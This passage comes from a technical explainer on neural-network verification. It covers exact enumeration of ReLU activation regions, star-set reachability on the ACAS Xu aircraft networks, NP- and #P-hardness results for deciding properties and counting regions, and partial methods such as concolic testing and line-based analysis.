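| Check the same property without enumeration, MathSAT | 38 | 43 minutes |
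| Check the same property without enumeration, Z3 | 38 | 5.9 days |

The smaller network has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 conceivable patterns. Böing and colleagues report that only about one per cent of patterns were feasible in their tests, which would be roughly 5,000 paths for this network. Layer-by-layer execution avoids most of the other 99 per cent because a contradiction in an early layer rules out every path that continues from it. Böing and colleagues also tried checking feasibility at other points, but one check after each layer gave the best balance between running time and parallel work.

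The one per cent figure can hardly apply to the larger network. One per cent of 2³⁸ is about 2.7 billion paths, and checking a property on all of them in 5 minutes 25 seconds would have required each of the 72 processors to handle more than 100,000 paths per second. SMT solvers are far slower than that. The feasible share must have been much smaller, but the paper doesn't give the number of paths or inputs for either network.

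Enumeration saves time over MathSAT only if the list of feasible paths is reused to check many properties of the same network. Each further property takes 5.4 minutes with the list and 43 minutes with MathSAT, a saving of 37.6 minutes. The enumeration took 900 minutes, so it saves time overall after about 24 properties (900/37.6), if they are all as difficult as this one. Compared with Z3 on the whole network, it saves time from the first property.

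This calculation uses elapsed time, which favours the method that ran in parallel. On the smaller network, parallel execution was six times as fast as sequential execution. If the same factor applies to both steps on the larger network, enumeration without parallel execution would take 90 hours and each property 32.5 minutes. If MathSAT used one processor, the list would then save time only after more than 500 properties. On the other hand, Böing and colleagues describe their implementation as very unoptimized. The experiment tested one property on one network of 38 ReLUs, so it gives little idea of where the break-even point lies for other networks.

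### Walking from region to region

Another approach starts from a single region and moves across its faces. Gaines and Bi run the network on any input to get a first activation pattern, which is feasible because an actual input produced it. Only some of the pattern's N inequalities form faces of the region. To test whether neuron i's inequality does, they loosen it by 1, keep all the others, and solve a linear program to find the farthest point in the loosened direction. If that point violates the original inequality, the inequality forms a face, and flipping the neuron's sign gives the pattern of the region on the other side. If it doesn't, the other inequalities already imply this one.

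The search adds each new neighbour to a queue and repeats the tests for each queued region until the queue is empty. It finds every region because a line between two typical points crosses the boundaries between them one at a time. With R regions it solves N·R linear programs, which is more than depth-first execution usually needs, because every region requires all N tests. But the search can begin at an input of interest, it records which regions touch, and if it stops early, every region it has listed is complete and known to be feasible.

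Regions can be close together even when there are many of them. Gaines and Bi prove that you can get from any region to any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^L faces, where m is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of hidden layers. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Their networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons have about five million regions, but they estimate that any two are at most about 71 faces apart.

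The method assumes that crossing a face flips exactly one sign, which holds for almost all weights but not for the seven-neuron network. In the right sector, the second neuron requires a − 2b > 0 and the fourth requires −a + 2b ≤ 0, so they share the boundary a = 2b. If the search loosens either inequality, the other still excludes the points beyond that boundary, so the search detects no face. The same happens with the first and third neurons. A search that starts in the right sector therefore stops after finding that sector's three regions and misses the other ten. Trained weights rarely coincide exactly, but duplicated neurons would cause this error.

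*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* lists other algorithms that combine or vary these ideas. Several move between neighbouring regions, one repeatedly divides regions along hyperplanes, one is based on tropical geometry, and some use mixed-integer programming. The mixed-integer approach gives each neuron a variable that is 0 or 1, and the solver enumerates every feasible assignment.

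### Star sets

Researchers often verify networks by *reachability analysis*, which finds which outputs are possible for a given set of inputs and whether any of them is unsafe. An exact analysis sends the whole input set through the network and splits it wherever a neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) describes this method, which uses the star sets mentioned earlier.

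Such a star is the set of points c + Vα for all α in a polyhedron P. The rules of symbolic execution update the centre c, the matrix V and the polyhedron P, with α as the vector of input symbols. An affine layer therefore changes only c and V, while a neuron whose input can have either sign splits the star in two and adds one inequality to P in each part.

For an example, take the seven-neuron network with a between 4 and 6 and b between −1 and 1. The centre is (5, 0), V is the identity matrix, and P contains all α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. The first layer's pre-activations are

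5 + α₁ + 2α₂, 5 + α₁ − 2α₂, −5 − α₁ − 2α₂ and −5 − α₁ + 2α₂.

The first two lie between 2 and 8 and the last two between −8 and −2, so nothing splits. The second layer's pre-activations are 8 + 2α₁, −1 + α₁ + 2α₂ and −6. Only the middle one can have either sign, so two stars reach the output:

- −8 − 2α₁ where α₁ + 2α₂ ≤ 1, with values from −10 to −6;
- −11 + α₁ + 6α₂ where α₁ + 2α₂ > 1, with values above −10 and up to −4.

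The possible outputs are therefore exactly the numbers from −10 to −4. If a safety rule requires an output below −3, the network satisfies it on this set of inputs. If the rule requires an output below −5, the second star contains the violations. Adding −11 + α₁ + 6α₂ ≥ −5 to that star's conditions describes every input that causes a violation.

An analysis could also describe each set directly by its inequalities in the current layer's space. Affine maps then require a lot of computation, because a matrix that reduces the number of dimensions gives no direct rule for transforming the inequalities. One remedy is to convert the inequalities to corners, map the corners and convert back, but a cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners. A star avoids this conversion because its inequalities always refer to α. In *NNV*, a paper about their verification tool of the same name, Tran, Yang and colleagues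 (2020) cite this conversion as one of the main reasons the direct method scales badly.

Very thin stars can make an exact method miss paths. Teuber and colleagues compare two networks by sending a star through one and then the resulting pieces of the input set through the other. If the second network is a copy with slightly rounded weights, corresponding neurons switch along almost the same hyperplane and cut off slivers. Floating-point solvers can wrongly report these slivers as empty. Teuber and colleagues therefore check each branch at least once with an exact solver, which uses fractions, before discarding it. Their first exact version took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) for nine comparisons.

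### Exact results on aircraft networks

The 45 ACAS Xu networks became the usual test for exact reachability. Researchers check them against properties that apply only to limited input ranges. Property 3, for example, requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presented the first results for star sets. The method suits parallel computing because the exact output of each layer is a union of stars, which different processors can handle. Urban and Miné (2021) report in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that, on ACAS Xu, the method is almost 19 times as fast as Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, and over 70 times as fast as the direct method with polyhedra.

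A year later, Tran and colleagues published running times for a faster version on four cores of a desktop computer. The table gives the total for all 45 networks.

| Tool | Property 3 (seconds) | Property 4 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 |
| NNV with exact stars | 1,371 | 470 |
| Marabou | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 |

All four tools found that each property holds for 42 networks and fails for three. The exact star method took about 30 seconds per network for property 3 and 10 for property 4. ReluVal was faster on both. It computes bounds on the outputs and divides the input range only where the bounds are too loose, so it doesn't have to analyze every path.

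The results depend heavily on the range of inputs. Tran and colleagues left out properties 1 and 2, partly because of their long running times. Both properties concern a distant, slower aircraft and cover a much larger part of the input space. In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) also found that property 1 required a lot of computation because of its many linear regions, though they could reuse its output sets for property 2. Antal and colleagues limited each experiment to 48 hours. Their exact analysis of property 2 gave correct results but ran out of time on three networks.

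Finding a violation can take much less computation than proving that none exists, because a search can stop at the first violation, while a proof by enumeration has to cover every region in the permitted range. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) searched the same networks region by region. They identified the networks that violate properties 3 and 4 after visiting one region in each, but needed up to 10,000 regions for most of those that violate property 2.

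Later tools still used star sets, but usually with approximations. *nnenum*, which took part in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), combines them with several levels of abstraction. It is still complete, meaning that it can in principle settle every question it accepts, but it doesn't have to list every path to do so.

### The largest complete enumerations

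The largest complete enumeration of a whole input space published in 2025 or 2026 appears to be by Gaines and Bi, who found about five million regions for a network with five inputs and 64 neurons. They divided the work among 32 processors and report run times of up to twelve hours for their largest networks.

With 64 neurons, five million regions require about 320 million linear programs, one per neuron in each region. If these searches took the full twelve hours, each processor solved roughly 230 linear programs per second, enough to complete three to four regions. At the same number of linear programs per second, 32 processors would take around 26 years to analyze an ACAS Xu network with about 20 billion regions, the typical number for its size. This estimate is optimistic because each linear program would have 300 inequalities instead of 64.

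Enumeration was even more limited on real data. For images, Gaines and Bi used the network's earlier layers to reduce each image to a few numbers and analysed only the layers after that. For MNIST, this left five inputs and three layers of eight neurons, and the search finished. For CIFAR-10, it left ten inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, and they stopped after eight million regions. A single layer of 128 neurons with ten inputs would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ regions.

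Larger networks are manageable when they have only two inputs. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) counted all the regions on a square for networks with five layers of 25 neurons. The networks averaged 6,717 or 8,560 regions, depending on how they were trained. They have about twice as many neurons as the networks with five million regions, so the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how much computation enumeration takes.

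### Storing the leaves

Storing a complete tree also takes memory. The affine function at each leaf has one coefficient for every pair of input and output, plus a constant for every output. For a network that takes 784 pixels and returns ten scores, that is 784 · 10 + 10 = 7,850 numbers, or 31,400 bytes in single precision, so a million leaves need about 31 gigabytes. Each test in the tree adds another 785 numbers, and a binary tree has one fewer test than leaves.

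The activation pattern is far smaller. A network with 200 neurons needs 200 bits, or 25 bytes, per leaf. The affine function can be recovered when needed by multiplying the layers' matrices together, but this takes extra computing time.

A narrow first layer offers another way to reduce storage. If it has 32 neurons, every later value depends on the image only through their 32 pre-activations. Each leaf can then store its function of these pre-activations in 32 · 10 + 10 = 330 numbers, and all leaves share one copy of the first layer's weights. Neither method helps much if there are 10³⁰ leaves, which would need 2.5 × 10³¹ bytes even at 25 bytes each.

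Sharing nodes also reduces storage, but the time savings are limited. If two paths reach the same W and b, everything after that point is the same affine computation, and an engine could continue once for both. But the union of their input sets may not be convex, and then a single linear program cannot check which branches they reach. The simplest case is a layer whose neurons are all off. Every later pre-activation is then constant, so the engine needs no further linear programs on that path.

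### Neurons whose sign is fixed

For many networks, valid inputs lie within known limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Some neurons have the same sign for every input within those limits, so the engine can remove their tests without losing any paths.

*Interval arithmetic* finds such neurons with the least computation. It takes a lower and an upper limit for each of a neuron's inputs, then adds up the smallest possible contribution of each weight to get a lower bound on the pre-activation, and the largest to get an upper bound. For the set of inputs in the star example, this fixes six of the seven neurons without solving any linear programs. Tran and colleagues use quick estimates of this kind inside their exact method to reduce the number of linear programs.

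Interval bounds can be very loose because they don't account for how neurons depend on one another. On the rectangle where the seven-neuron network returns zero, with a between −1 and 1 and b between −1/2 and 1/2, all four first-layer pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so each output lies between 0 and 2. The first neuron of the second layer adds the four outputs and subtracts 2, which gives an interval upper bound of 6, but the true maximum is 0. Reaching 6 would require all four outputs to equal 2 at the same time, and the first and third neurons, for instance, can never both be on.

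Plate and colleagues describe a tighter method that solves two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound. The programs replace the bend of each ReLU with a straight line as an upper limit on its output. In the example, each first-layer output is then at most half its pre-activation plus 1. The four pre-activations sum to zero, so the four outputs sum to at most 4, and the neuron's upper bound falls from 6 to 2, which is still too high to prove that the neuron is always off. An exact test would have to consider the different sign combinations in the first layer, which is the work the bounds are meant to avoid.

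Plate and colleagues found that, for one group of networks, such tighter bounds reduced the average time a mixed-integer solver took to find the network's minimum from 147 to 49 seconds, without changing the networks. They measured optimisation, so the saving for full enumeration could be quite different.

### Networks with fewer regions

If designers are allowed to change the network, they can try to give it fewer regions. Plate and colleagues propose a method that works on a trained network and takes only seconds on their two-input examples. It runs the network on thousands of sample inputs, then makes three changes.

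1. If a neuron is on for at most ten per cent of the samples, the method lowers its bias until it's off for all of them, provided the necessary shift is not too large. It adjusts the next layer's biases to compensate for the average error and removes the neuron.
2. If two neurons in a layer have almost proportional outputs and are usually on together, it removes one and transfers its effect to the other.
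3. If a neuron is on for at least 90 per cent of the samples, it raises the bias until the neuron is on for all of them, and then treats it as always on.

In a small demonstration with random weights, these steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44. The reduction was smaller in trained networks. Plate and colleagues trained networks to approximate a standard test function with two inputs, and compared their method with two established ways of shrinking a network. They trained some of the networks with a penalty on large weights. *Distillation* trains a smaller network from scratch to imitate the original. *Pruning* here removes the neurons with the smallest weights and briefly retrains the rest. The table gives averages for the networks trained without the penalty. R² measures how well the network fits the test data, and 1 is a perfect fit.

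| Network | Regions | R² | Time to obtain it from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 2.7 s |
| Pruned | 5,154 | 0.8642 | 92 s |
| Distilled | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 765 s |

Region reduction removed about 16 per cent of the regions, and 18 per cent (from 8,560 to 7,045) in the networks trained with the penalty. Distillation left fewer regions and gave higher accuracy, but took almost 300 times as long. A few extra minutes of training hardly matter when an exhaustive search would run for years, so distillation looks like the better choice there. Neither method comes close to the reduction of many orders of magnitude that a typical image network would need.

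Fewer regions also don't always make other kinds of analysis faster. The original networks trained with the penalty had more regions than those trained without it, yet the solver found their minimum in 10 seconds on average, compared with 147 seconds for the networks trained without it. Such penalties can give neurons tighter bounds and more stable signs, which help a solver that doesn't visit every region, whereas a full enumeration has to visit them all.

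Region reduction changes the function the network computes, unlike pruning infeasible paths early or fixing neurons with proven bounds. It classifies neurons by their behavior on sampled inputs, so a neuron treated as always on may still switch off at an input that wasn't sampled. Symbolic execution of the reduced network is therefore exact for that network but only approximate for the original, and the results are exact for the program in use only if the reduced network is the one deployed.

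## Why no general algorithm is expected to avoid the blow-up

Enumeration visits every feasible path, but an engineer may only want to know how many regions a network has, or whether it can ever advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. Listing the regions, counting them and deciding one property are different problems, and a proof that one is hard doesn't by itself show that the others are.

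The image network from earlier has 100 linearly independent weight vectors in its first layer, so it has at least 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and listing them all takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Counting them can be much easier. For example, if that layer is the only hidden layer, there are exactly 2¹⁰⁰ regions. Deciding whether a property holds can also be easy. If the output is a sum of ReLU outputs with positive weights, it can never be negative, however many regions the network has.

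In complexity theory, *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting valid certificates. A problem is solvable in *polynomial space* if some algorithm solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. "#P-hard" has the corresponding meaning for counting problems. Most computer scientists believe that P, the class of yes-or-no problems with polynomial-time algorithms, differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

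### Writing a formula as a network

The decision problem is to determine, given a network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, whether any permitted input produces an output that meets the output conditions. The output conditions usually describe a failure, in which case "yes" means that the network can fail.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented the solver of that name, argues in an appendix that this problem is NP-complete. To show that it is NP-hard, the paper translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of *clauses* such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", each with three variables or negated variables. Solving 3-SAT means determining whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

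Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x₂" becomes 1 − x₂. The clause above then becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

If at least one of the three parts is true, they add up to at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and y is 1. If all three are false, which happens only for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. The ReLU ensures that a clause with three true parts counts no more than a clause with one. For a formula with m clauses, the network adds up the m values of y. The sum is m exactly when all clauses are true, so deciding whether the output can be m is the same as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

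This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. For example, the formula made of all eight clauses that contain x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either plain or negated, is unsatisfiable because every choice of true and false violates one of the clauses. But if all three inputs are 1/2, the terms of each clause add up to 3/2, so every y is 1 and the output is 8.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with two more ReLUs per variable. For a small number ε, the network computes

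max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

and the result has to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this leaves only values of x within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, show that it excludes nothing between 0 and 1. At x = 1/2, for instance, both terms are zero, and zero is a permitted result. The original reduction would therefore classify the eight-clause formula as satisfiable.

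The repair is small. The sum max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) is the distance |x − 1/2|. For x between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at the two ends. Sälzer and Lange use this to put the whole construction into one hidden layer. For n variables, their network computes

|x₁ − 1/2| + … + |xₙ − 1/2| − (the sum of the clauses' ReLU terms),

with all inputs between 0 and 1. The distances add up to at most n/2, and the ReLU terms can only lower the result. The output is therefore n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. For the eight-clause formula, it would have to reach 3/2. It is 1/2 at every corner of the cube, where one clause is false, and 0 at the centre.

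The network has two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so a computer can construct it quickly. A fast algorithm for deciding properties of networks with one hidden layer and one output would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard for deeper networks even when their weights and biases take only three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number.

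Restricting the inputs to a small neighbourhood doesn't remove the worst case. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves hardness for one hidden layer and one output on every set of inputs that contains an open set, such as a small ball. This is plausible because the output of a network without biases scales with its input. If the output is positive at x, it is also positive at x/1000, so if any input gives a positive output, some input in a ball around the origin does too.

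### One path as a certificate

To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used an input that causes the failure as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it. However, a certificate also has to be short, and they didn't show that such an input can always be written with few enough digits.

Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. The pattern's path condition and the conditions on the inputs and outputs form a linear program that has a solution exactly when some input follows this path and causes the failure. Their argument also closes the original gap, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length.

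The certificate is therefore a single path through the program, and checking it means solving the linear program that symbolic execution would solve at the end of that path. The hard part is finding the right path among up to 2^N, since checking any one of them is easy. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, 2^N is a constant and the problem can be solved in polynomial time, no matter how many inputs the network has.

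No similarly short certificate is known for safety. One failing path proves that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to rule out failure on every path. If every safe network had a short proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. Most researchers think the two classes differ.

### Counting regions

The difficulty of counting regions depends on the number of hidden layers and on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* begins with the simpler problem of deciding whether a network has more than one region.

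With one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time under all six definitions. For the definitions that depend only on the network's function, it checks whether the neurons' bends cancel by grouping the neurons that share a hyperplane and adding up the bends in each group. If every total is zero, the function is affine and has one region. For example, both neurons in max(0, x) − max(0, −x) switch at x = 0, but their bends are equal and opposite, so the function is simply x.

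The exact count is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. Take the network with three inputs that computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₃) + max(0, x₁ − x₃).

A layer of three neurons that compare each pair of three inputs has six regions, because its activation pattern depends only on the order of the inputs. The other two of the eight possible patterns would need a cycle, such as x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁. More generally, a layer of such neurons can be represented by a graph with one node per input and an edge for every neuron that compares two inputs. Each region corresponds to a way of directing all the edges without creating a cycle. Finding one such way is easy, since it's enough to number the nodes and point each edge towards the higher number, but counting all of them is #P-complete. Nathan Linial used this fact to prove that counting the pieces of a hyperplane arrangement is #P-complete,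 and the hardness of counting a network's regions follows from his result.

This result depends on exact coincidences, such as the three planes in the example all meeting in one line. After a small random change to the weights, the planes would meet in a point, and the earlier formula, which holds for almost all weights, would give eight regions. The hardness result therefore matters for networks with many exact zeros or repeated values, for example after removing individual weights or rounding them to a few levels.

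#### Two or more hidden layers

With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to tell whether there is more than one region. Stargalla and colleagues again start from a formula with n variables. Let D(x) be the sum of the distances from each input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let ε = 1/(n + 1). Their network computes

max(0, ε − D(x) − (the sum of the clauses' ReLU terms)).

At an input that satisfies the formula, D and all the clause terms are zero, so the output is ε. The function has a small spike around each such input and is zero away from these spikes. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the term of a false clause is large enough to keep the output at zero near each corner of the cube, and D is large enough to do so everywhere else. The network then computes the constant zero function, which has one region.

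The proof covers the four definitions based on the network's function. It doesn't cover activation regions, because a network can have several of them even when its output is zero everywhere. A network has more than one activation region whenever at least one neuron in the first layer has a non-zero weight.

Deciding whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete. Hardness follows from the same construction, because checking whether a network always outputs zero is a special case. With one hidden layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

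Approximating the number of regions is no easier in the worst case. With three hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues shape the spikes so that each satisfying choice adds 2ⁿ regions. An unsatisfiable formula then gives one region and a satisfiable formula at least 1 + 2ⁿ, so an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of 2ⁿ (about a million for 20 inputs) would tell them apart. With two hidden layers, they place k copies of the spike network side by side, give each copy its own inputs and add up the outputs. The combined network has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2^k if it is satisfiable. Nobody knows whether approximate counting is also hard with one hidden layer.

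Memory is less of an obstacle than time. An algorithm can count activation regions by testing each of the 2^N patterns with linear programming and storing only a running total. For 300 neurons, the total takes about 300 bits, but the loop has 2³⁰⁰ steps. An algorithm can also count affine regions in polynomial space, by going through every affine function whose coefficients are short enough to occur and checking whether some pattern produces it. It is unclear whether any finite algorithm exists for convex regions, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the input space into polyhedra.

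### Few inputs or few layers

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse layer-by-layer enumeration for networks with n inputs and L hidden layers of at most m neurons. They show that it can decide a property in time

m^(L·n)

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. If n and L are both fixed, this is polynomial in the width m. "Polynomial" doesn't mean fast, however. For the ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the first factor is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is only an upper limit, and a very loose one.

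The problem remains NP-hard if only the depth or only the number of inputs is fixed. The 3-SAT network has a single hidden layer, but its number of inputs grows with the formula. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with one input, if the depth can grow. This is less surprising given the tent network from earlier, whose L layers produce 2^L pieces on a single interval.

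Some questions can be decided by algorithms in which the number of inputs, n, affects only a separate factor and not the exponent of m. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found one that decides whether a ReLU layer is *injective*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Going through all the regions takes about mⁿ steps, while their algorithm takes about (n + 1)ⁿ, apart from polynomial factors. With five inputs, (n + 1)ⁿ is 7,776 for a layer of any width.

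Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists for deciding whether the output is ever positive. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours, and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. Their network has only one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node of that colour. The 3-SAT reduction can't provide this evidence because it uses a separate input for every variable.

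Each node gets a number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, a sum of 9 can only come from 1 and 8. The network can therefore detect an edge from the sum of two inputs. It adds up one term per colour, which peaks at 1 when the input is the number of a node, and one term per pair of colours, which peaks at 1 when the two inputs belong to connected nodes. The output reaches its highest possible value, k + k(k − 1)/2, only if the k nodes exist. Otherwise it stays at least 1 below that value, so with a suitable output bias, the output is positive for some input exactly when the k nodes exist.

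A large graph becomes a wide network with few inputs. Froese and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case. Their proof assumes the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which implies that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

### What depends on P differing from NP

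The lower limit for listing holds unconditionally, because no algorithm can write 2¹⁰⁰ items in fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The other results are conditional. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every property of every ReLU network or approximate the number of regions within the factors above. No polynomial-time algorithm can count exactly in that case either, because the number of certificates shows whether any exist.

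If P equalled NP, deciding properties and proving safety would both take polynomial time. Exact counting might still be hard, because nobody has shown that P = NP would make it easy. The claim that enumeration is essentially optimal needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which could be false even if P ≠ NP.

None of these results gives a lower bound on the running time for a network of a particular size. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(N/100) steps for N ReLUs would be consistent with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its running time is exponential, but it would need only eight steps for 300 ReLUs.

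### Worst cases and trained networks

A common objection to the hardness proofs is that nobody trains a network to encode a 3-SAT formula. The proofs establish that some networks are hard to analyse, but they don't establish that a network trained on aircraft data is one of them. Katz and colleagues expected their solver to perform poorly in the worst case but reasonably in practice. On the ACAS Xu networks, it always nested far fewer case distinctions than there were ReLUs.

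The objection is strong when the task is to decide a property, but the same trained network can be easy to analyse for one question and hard for another. In one of Katz and colleagues' tests, on a network with only five inputs, proving that small changes to an input never alter the network's advice took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for changes of up to 0.1.

The objection fails for listing regions, because even ordinary networks have too many to list. The MNIST network with three layers of 32 neurons probably has over four billion.

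It is less clear whether regions can be counted faster in trained networks. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that they may be, because trained networks seem to have fewer regions, but having few regions doesn't by itself make counting easy. The spike network for an unsatisfiable formula has only one region under the definitions based on the function it computes, and confirming that there is only one is as hard as proving the formula unsatisfiable.

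Sälzer and Lange consider it unlikely that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks for which deciding properties takes polynomial time. They show that even simple classes contain hard cases, but they don't show how often training produces them. A supplier who wants to prevent an audit can use the reduction to build a hard case into a network deliberately.

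## Executing only some of the paths

The hardness results concern algorithms that must answer every question about every network. An analyst often has a narrower question, such as why the network misclassified one image, or whether it can produce a dangerous output for inputs in a certain range. Schlüter and Nolte call the usual remedy *partial symbolic execution*, which skips some paths or follows them only partway. Full execution is complete and exact, and each partial method keeps a different part of that guarantee.

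### One path

*Concolic* execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on a concrete input and records the symbolic state. At every neuron it takes the branch the input takes, so it never forks and needs no linear programs. On a ReLU network this requires about one matrix product per layer. It gives the exact affine function for that input and the exact polyhedron where that function holds.

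DeepCheck, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues, executes only some of the paths through a network that classifies MNIST images. The network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of ten neurons each and ten outputs, and it classifies 92 per cent of images correctly. They analysed ten training images, one of each digit.

DeepCheck first ranks the pixels by importance, using the formula for the predicted class's score. One ranking uses each pixel's coefficient, another uses the coefficient's absolute value, and a third uses the coefficient times the pixel's value. If black is stored as zero, this product equals the amount the score would fall if the pixel turned black and no neuron switched. The coefficients are the partial derivatives that ordinary gradient methods compute.

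To look for an attack, the tool then treats one pixel as an unknown and keeps the other 783 fixed. It uses the solver Z3 to search for a pixel value that leaves the activation pattern unchanged but gives another class the highest score. With one unknown, every inequality in the path condition is an upper or lower limit on that pixel.

In the seven-neuron network, such a search can find an attack or miss one, depending on which outputs change the label. If the search starts at (3, 1) and varies only a, then b stays at 1 and the four recorded inequalities become a > −2, a > 2, a > 1 and a ≤ 4. This path therefore covers 2 < a ≤ 4, where the output is −2a + 2. If outputs below −5 had a different label, a = 4 would be an attack, because it gives −6. If only outputs above 0 had a different label, the search would fail, because outputs on this path lie between −6 and −2. An attack would still exist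 at a = 11, where the network returns 1, but the second neuron of the second layer is on at that input, which puts it on a path the search never examines.

An attack that DeepCheck finds is real unless rounding error invalidates it. A failed search shows only that no permitted value of the chosen pixel changes the label while every neuron keeps its sign.

For the image of a 3, only one pixel allowed an attack of this kind. Turning it black changed the network's classification to 8. Checking pixels in order of coefficient times value found it on the 21st attempt, while scanning from the top left corner took 346. The choice of ranking matters a great deal, since the same pixel ranked 169th by coefficient and 254th by absolute value. Across the ten images, the best ranking took at most 21 attempts, and scanning took between 71 and 516.

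Gopinath and colleagues also tried changing two pixels at once. They took the 39 most important pixels of the same image, which form 741 pairs, and found attacks for 93 of them. These include all 38 pairs containing the pixel that works alone, which had to succeed because the second pixel can keep its value. The other 55 attacks are new. For seven of the ten digits, changing the two top-ranked pixels gave an attack, but in five of those cases one of them was enough alone. Ten training images and one small network are too few to show that the ranking works in general.

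DeepConcolic, which Youcheng Sun and colleagues presented in 2018, repeats the single-path analysis to build a set of tests. It picks a goal that the existing tests miss, such as a neuron that has never been on. It then takes a test that comes close to the goal, keeps the signs of all neurons in earlier layers, reverses the sign of the chosen neuron and solves for a nearby input. It runs the network on that input to start the next round. NeuroSPF works similarly to DeepCheck. According to Schlüter and Nolte, it is used for coverage-based testing and for finding adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that the network misclassifies), and its Java output lets users apply existing analysis tools.

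Branch coverage is a weak guarantee. Two inputs with opposite activation patterns would together take both branches of all 30 neurons in the MNIST network but execute only two of about a billion conceivable paths.

### Lines and planes through the input space

A concolic search with one free pixel follows a line through the input space but stops at the edge of the first region. An analyst can instead follow the whole line and record every region it meets. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur published an algorithm for this under the name ExactLine. It needs no linear programs, because the pieces of a line are segments and two endpoints determine everything about a segment:

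1. Begin with the two ends of the line as a list of points.
2. At an affine layer, apply the layer to every point in the list. The values between neighbouring points still change linearly.
3. At a ReLU layer, look for neurons whose pre-activation has opposite signs at two neighbouring points. Find each crossing by interpolation and add it to the list. Then apply ReLU to all the points.
4. After the last layer, the list contains every place where the output can change its formula.

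Along the line b = 1 in the seven-neuron network, the first layer's pre-activations go from (2, −2, −2, 2) at a = 0 to (14, 10, −14, −10) at a = 12. Only the second and fourth neurons change sign, both at a = 2, so the list of points is now 0, 2, 12. In the second layer, the second neuron's pre-activation is −4, −2 and 8 at these points, so it crosses zero a fifth of the way from 2 to 12, at a = 4. The other two neurons in that layer keep their signs.

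| a | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −2 | −2 | −6 | 2 |

The output is flat up to a = 2, falls until a = 4, and then rises, passing zero at a = 10. On this stretch of the line, the output is above 0 exactly when a is greater than 10, which settles the question that the single-path search left open.

*Integrated gradients*, an explanation method, averages the network's gradient along such a line, from a blank image to the real one. The average is normally estimated from sample points, but the gradient is constant on each piece, so it can be computed exactly from the list as a finite sum.

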